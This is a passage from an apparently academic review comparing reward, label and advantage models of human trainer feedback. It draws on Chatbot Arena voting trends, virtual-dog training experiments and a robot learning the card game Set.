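Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, are evidence that raters' standards change over time. Voters can choose one answer or reject both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on pairs of models that had not changed and found that voters judged them more harshly month after month for over a year. Measured changes in the prompts, the website and the way companies ran the models did not explain the trend.

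The models improved greatly, yet the share of votes across the whole site that rejected both answers ended near where it had started. Raters who compare each answer with a rising average would produce this pattern, just as exact advantage feedback averages zero no matter how good the dog becomes.

People casting their first recorded vote also became harsher, so voter fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. Returning voters grew harsher over time too. The strength of the better model in a voter's previous comparison had no detectable effect, so voters did not seem to be reacting to the last good answer they had seen.

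This is related to policy-dependent feedback, but the models in these pairs were not learning, so their own progress could not have raised the standard. Voters probably expected more because AI models in general had improved. COACH assumes that feedback depends on the policy of the agent being trained, and it has no term for what trainers have seen other agents do.

The shift affects ratings more than comparisons. Voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. A stricter standard lowers the scores of both answers, so the difference between them remains, as in Ji and Chen's five-second comparisons. A developer who pools a year of "desirable" and "undesirable" marks would mix lenient and strict ones. KTO's moving reference point would not correct this, because it changes with the model being trained, not with the people rating it.

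## How well each interpretation explains what trainers do

When people compare clips, researchers can score competing models by how well each one predicts the choices. For live praise and scolding, the best available test is to compare the predictions of the reward, label and advantage interpretations with what trainers did in separate experiments, most of which used virtual dogs.

The table's reward column assumes a fixed set of incentives that would bring a reward-maximizing dog to the house. The label and advantage columns assume that trainers follow those interpretations exactly.

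| Pattern | Reward | Label | Advantage | What trainers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour by a dog that used to trample, detour, or go direct | Same response to all three | Scold, scold, scold | Praise, nothing, scold | Praise, scold, scold |
| Correct step by a dog that has mastered the route | Same incentive as before | Praise, as before | Nothing | Praise, still 0.43 after seven perfect days, but fading |
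| Total feedback around the six-step loop | Zero or less | Can be positive | Negative | +1.20 for new dogs, +0.67 after two perfect days, +0.19 after seven |
| Step back along the path | No gain from pacing | Scold | Scold, if the dog usually goes forward | 16 of 39 people praised it |
| Silence | A payment of zero | Same meaning all session | The dog did about as well as usual | Followed mistakes in 55% of volunteers' sessions, and trainers seldom changed the habit |
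| Total praise against total scolding | No fixed balance | Depends on how often the dog is right | Equal | Usually more praise |

Labels come closest overall, but they miss the praise for the improving dog, which is the result that motivated COACH.

### The dog that trainers scolded for its usual behaviour

The three-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues is the fairest comparison because everyone judged the same step. The average feedback was +9.8 for the improving dog, −18.3 for the steady one and −10.8 for the degrading one, and no interpretation matches all three.

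Some mixture of the interpretations might do better. We can fit each candidate as closely as possible to the three averages, treating the groups as equal in size. The last column gives the typical error in slider points (the square root of the average squared error).

| Model of the trainer | Numbers to choose | Improving | Steady | Degrading | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward or label | 1 | −6.4 | −6.4 | −6.4 | 11.9 |
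| Advantage | 1 | +10.3 | 0 | −10.3 | 10.6 |
| Fixed label plus advantage | 2 | +3.9 | −6.4 | −16.7 | 8.4 |
| Advantage against an expected standard | 2 | +4.0 | −12.5 | −16.6 | 5.8 |
| Fixed label plus a bonus for improvement | 2 | +9.8 | −14.6 | −14.6 | 3.1 |

Adding advantage to a label does not solve the problem. The label contributes the same amount to every group, and the advantages of the detour are evenly spaced at +1, 0 and −1, so the steady dog should land halfway between the other two. It was 17.8 points below that midpoint of −0.5. If each group had 15 to 30 people, the gap would be roughly 2.4 to 3.4 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

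The same argument applies if different trainers use different schemes. If some people label steps and others give advantages, the labellers add the same amount to every group, so the group averages are still evenly spaced. People who praise any permitted tile don't change the spacing either, because they would praise the detour whatever the dog had done before. Trainers may well use a mix of schemes, but some of them must be doing something other than giving fixed feedback or exact advantages.

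Adding an expected standard helps a little. Suppose the owner expects the dog to beat its usual value by about three quarters of a point, but never to do better than the direct path. The steady dog now disappoints the owner by repeating itself. The degrading dog disappoints only slightly more than before, because the owner could not expect it to improve on the best route. The model still predicts the harshest response to the degrading dog.

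In the best-fitting model, the trainer labels the detour wrong and adds a bonus when it improves on the dog's earlier behavior, with no extra penalty when the dog gets worse. This is plausible, since people might treat one lapse by a good dog as an accident. But the model uses two adjustable numbers to fit three averages, and it was chosen after seeing the result. A label with a more lenient standard for bad dogs would fit equally well.

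One trainer has described deliberately raising the standard. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, had 22 people press buttons to praise or criticize a robot arm trying to put a cup over a small ball-shaped robot. One participant said they tolerated wrong attempts at first, then gave more negative feedback once the robot could catch better, to make it faster. This is successive approximation by a single person, which the three-dog experiment could not show. However, the evidence is only an interview remark, and the robot was replaying recorded attempts rather than learning from the trainer.

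### Praise that fades after there is nothing left to learn

In the longer experiment by Ho and colleagues, praise for correct steps never fell to zero, the value it would have for a perfect dog if feedback were exactly the advantage. If praise declined as steadily as their fitted line assumes, it fell by about 0.3 after the dog stopped improving on day 5. At that rate, it would have reached zero around day 21.

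A trainer who gives labels would not reduce praise unless they got bored. A trainer who gives advantages but is unsure how reliable the dog is would reduce it gradually. Suppose that after n perfect walks the owner puts the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2), and expects the dog to trample the garden otherwise. The advantage of the direct path is then 2/(n + 2), which falls by two thirds, from 0.67 after one perfect walk to 0.22 after seven. Trainers' praise fell by less than half between day 5 and day 12. Uncertainty could explain part of the decline, but some praise seems to be just for doing the right thing.

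### Why loops count against advantage too

Positive reward cycles are evidence against exact advantage as well as against the reward interpretation. Without discounting, and in a yard where each step has a certain result, the value of an action is its task reward plus the value of the next tile, so

A(s, a) = R(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

If the trainer's estimate of the dog's habits stays the same throughout a loop, each V is added once and subtracted once, so the total feedback equals the total task reward whatever those habits are. For the six-step loop, the total is −5, from six half-point step penalties and two garden penalties. Advantage feedback can therefore contain a positive cycle only if the task itself does.

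Trainers' totals for this loop were positive on average, although the last was too small to distinguish from zero. A trainer who gave advantages plus a little encouragement would also produce positive totals, as long as the encouragement added more than 0.83 points to every response. Encouragement would also explain the surplus of praise and the praise for mastered steps. But it would predict praise for the steady dog's detour, which has an advantage of zero, and trainers scolded the dog for it. A label plus an improvement bonus fits all of these results, because the label explains both the continued praise for mastered steps and the scolding.

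### Permitted tiles

Nothing in the table predicts the feedback of the 16 people who praised any step onto a path tile, forwards or backwards. Their feedback resembles the task reward with one point added. For an ordinary step, that reward depends only on the tile the dog enters, at −0.5 for path and −1.5 for garden. Adding one point gives +0.5 and −0.5, which corresponds to praise for permitted tiles and scolding for forbidden ones. These trainers may have been reporting how good each tile was, on a scale where an ordinary step counted as good.

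The instructions may have encouraged this. Ho and colleagues told participants that the dogs should reach the house "by staying along the path and staying out of the garden", which names the tiles. MacGlashan and colleagues asked for the dog to reach its goal as fast as possible, which makes direction and distance matter. At least half of the people training their steady dog scolded it for a step onto a permitted tile. Zhang and colleagues warn that instructions can change the nature of the feedback, and that researchers need to control for the instructions, the task and the trainer.

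The overall average for state training is also not very informative. Across all 24 steps in the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, feedback averaged −0.03, so praise and scolding nearly balanced. Feedback equal to the exact advantage would average zero if the dogs moved at random. But half of the steps enter garden tiles and half enter the path or the house, so feedback would also average zero if someone praised one kind of step and scolded the other by the same amount.

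### When trainers say nothing

If feedback is advantage, the meaning of a trainer's silence should change as the agent improves. The cartoon dog, for example, chased rats in one of four directions. If a correct run is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a dog that guesses is right one time in four, so a correct run has an advantage of +0.75 and a mistake −0.25. Once the dog is right nine times in ten, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. A trainer who responds only to large advantages, positive or negative, would at first praise successes and ignore mistakes, and later ignore successes and scold mistakes.

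In the volunteer studies by Loftin and colleagues, trainers seldom switched to punishing mistakes and staying silent about correct actions. Few changed strategy partway through, and punishment-focused sessions were rare. Most of the silence in these data seems to come from trainers' personal habits, while their judgments of which actions are correct stay fixed. However, the few sessions that went from ignoring mistakes to scolding them did change in the direction that the advantage interpretation predicts.

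### Feedback on what the learner seems to believe

Under all three interpretations, trainers judge an action by its consequences or by its place in the target policy. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) found that teachers also respond to what an action suggests about the learner's understanding.

The researchers showed 243 online participants 64 objects that varied in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern, each with two possible values. One target object was worth 100 points, and every other object was worth 1. The participants knew the target, but a supposed partner chose objects without knowing it. After each choice, the participant rated it on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", which the researchers coded from −2 to 2.

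The partners were scripted. On the second choice they matched the target's shape, and on the third its shape and colour. On the fourth, every partner chose an object with exactly two matching features, but different ones:

| Partner | Features matched on the fourth choice | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Shape (matched twice before) and pattern (new) | −0.27 |
| Incidental | Colour (matched once before) and pattern (new) | −0.93 |
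| Novel | Tone and pattern (both new) | −1.32 |

Reward trainers and label trainers should both treat these choices alike, because each choice is worth one point and each is wrong. Advantage does not distinguish them either. No choice is better than the one before in points, and each partner had two matching features on both the third and fourth choices. Yet the average feedback varies by more than one step of the scale (p < 0.001 for the overall difference).

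Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers were building on common ground. Teachers could tell that a partner had understood earlier feedback when the partner kept the shape. That progress seemed to be lost if the partner dropped both known features, even though two new matches gave the partner more information.

A simpler explanation is that people mind losing a feature more than they value gaining one. This would explain the feedback given to the novel partner, who lost two features while the others lost one. It does not explain why dropping the shape lowered feedback for the incidental partner more than dropping the colour did for the base partner, unless people also mind more about losing features held for longer. Shape may have been more noticeable than colour, and Sarin and Cushman acknowledge that they always used the same features. They left a formal model to future work, so there is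 no formula yet to compare with COACH's.

### Has anyone fitted the models to the same trainers?

As of October 2026, no study appears to have fitted both COACH's advantage model and a label model to the same live feedback and reported which predicted it better. MacGlashan and colleagues did not fit a formula to the responses, and Ho and colleagues modelled only the learners. The existing direct tests between models use people's comparisons of clips. In those tests, regret fit better than partial return, though even regret may leave out some of what people weigh, according to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025).

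*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fit on live ratings. Its 36 participants watched a robot play Set, a game in which the player looks for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features. Each board had one correct set. Participants scored the robot from 1 to 10 after every attempt.

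The researchers predicted each person's scores from how many of the three cards in an attempt belonged to the correct set and how many of the four features met the rule. Together, these counts accounted for an average of 84% of the variation in a person's scores, with a range from 61% to 98%. Seven participants gave significant weight only to the features, nine only to the cards, and 20 to both.

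Much of the 84% that a formula can explain comes from the difference between successes and failures. Each person scored 34 attempts, of which the eight successes averaged 9.9 and the failures averaged 4.2. Knowing only whether the robot succeeded accounts for about 57% of the variation in all scores taken together. So although these formulas ignore what the robot did earlier, the 84% is weaker evidence against policy-dependent feedback than it seems.

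The robot also followed scripts in which it mostly got closer to the answer, so any credit people gave for improvement would partly look like credit for correct cards and features. The scripts would allow a better test, because an attempt with no correct cards and three correct features appears on four boards. It was the first attempt on two boards, followed steady improvement on a third, and came after the robot lost two correct cards one at a time on a fourth. If people scored these equally correct attempts differently, the fixed formulas would be leaving out something that affected the scores. Georgiou and colleagues do not report that comparison, and none of their formulas explicitly represents labels or advantage.

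Such data are scarce because researchers often test on simulated trainers. Huang and colleagues found that 13 of 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback used simulated trainers, three of them exclusively. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning algorithms published from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested on people other than their authors. In the paper's own study, eight people rated recorded clips, and the number of rating levels they used ranged from 4 to 12. Fitting a model to pooled data would blend such habits, so comparing models requires enough feedback from each trainer to fit the models to each person separately.

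Asking trainers how they give feedback is a poor substitute for observing it. Huang and colleagues had participants adjust sliders until a simulated trainer gave feedback the way they thought they had. Participants' settings for how much they leaned towards praise correlated with their real feedback (rank correlation 0.63), but their settings for strictness did not (−0.01).

### A good description and a good learning rule

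Even a perfect model of trainers would not settle which algorithm should learn from them, because an algorithm can succeed when its assumptions about their feedback are wrong. An owner might give +1 for a right step, −1 for a wrong one, and a bonus of 1.7 for any step that beats the dog's usual behaviour, which is about the ratio that fits the three-dog experiment.

| First step | Dog usually tramples | Dog usually detours | Dog usually goes direct |
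|---|---|---|---|
| Up (direct path) | +2.7 | +2.7 | +1 |
| Left (detour) | +0.7 | −1 | −1 |
| Right (garden) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

These numbers are not advantages, and no constant makes them so. But the direct path always gets the highest number, so COACH's basic rule always raises the dog's preference for it on average, although slowly if the dog rarely tries it. Advise, whose model matches the label part of this owner's feedback, would count the early praise for the detour and need later scoldings to cancel it. With a long eligibility trace, COACH would lose this strength, because the praise for mastered steps could reinforce pacing.

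Both algorithms fail when an owner praises every permitted tile. With a more accurate model of this owner, the dog could conclude only that the direction is still unknown.

Huang and colleagues tested how imperfect trainers affect an algorithm that combines Q-learning and TAMER, using a simulated taxi task. Slower, rarer and less accurate feedback all delayed learning. Leniency did the most damage. As the simulated trainer accepted more actions that were good but not the best, the agent did worse, until it could not learn the task. A bias towards praise made little difference unless the trainer never criticized.

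They also report that real participants were more lenient than the perfect trainer, mostly scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 on a strictness scale from 0 to 1. But some of the apparent leniency may be carelessness, which an algorithm would need to handle differently. The scale averages the rank of the praised actions with one minus the rank of the criticized ones, so a person pressing buttons at random would score 0.5.

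Georgiou and colleagues provide the clearest case of consistent feedback that trains a learner badly. They used each participant's fitted formula to score attempts on 10 million simulated boards of eight cards, and trained a neural network to predict the scores. The network then chose the three cards with the highest predicted score. Its final accuracy on new boards averaged 62.9%, compared with 1.8% for random guessing, but ranged from 3.2% to 100% depending on whose formula supplied the scores.

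Any formula with positive weights gives its highest score to the correct set, because only that set has three correct cards and four correct features, so the worst results did not come from trainers who wanted the wrong thing. Some formulas may have worked better than others because a network can work out the feature rule from the three chosen cards alone, but has to solve the whole board to count correct cards. Participants who said they knew machine learning well did not have significantly more effective formulas than the others (p = 0.13).
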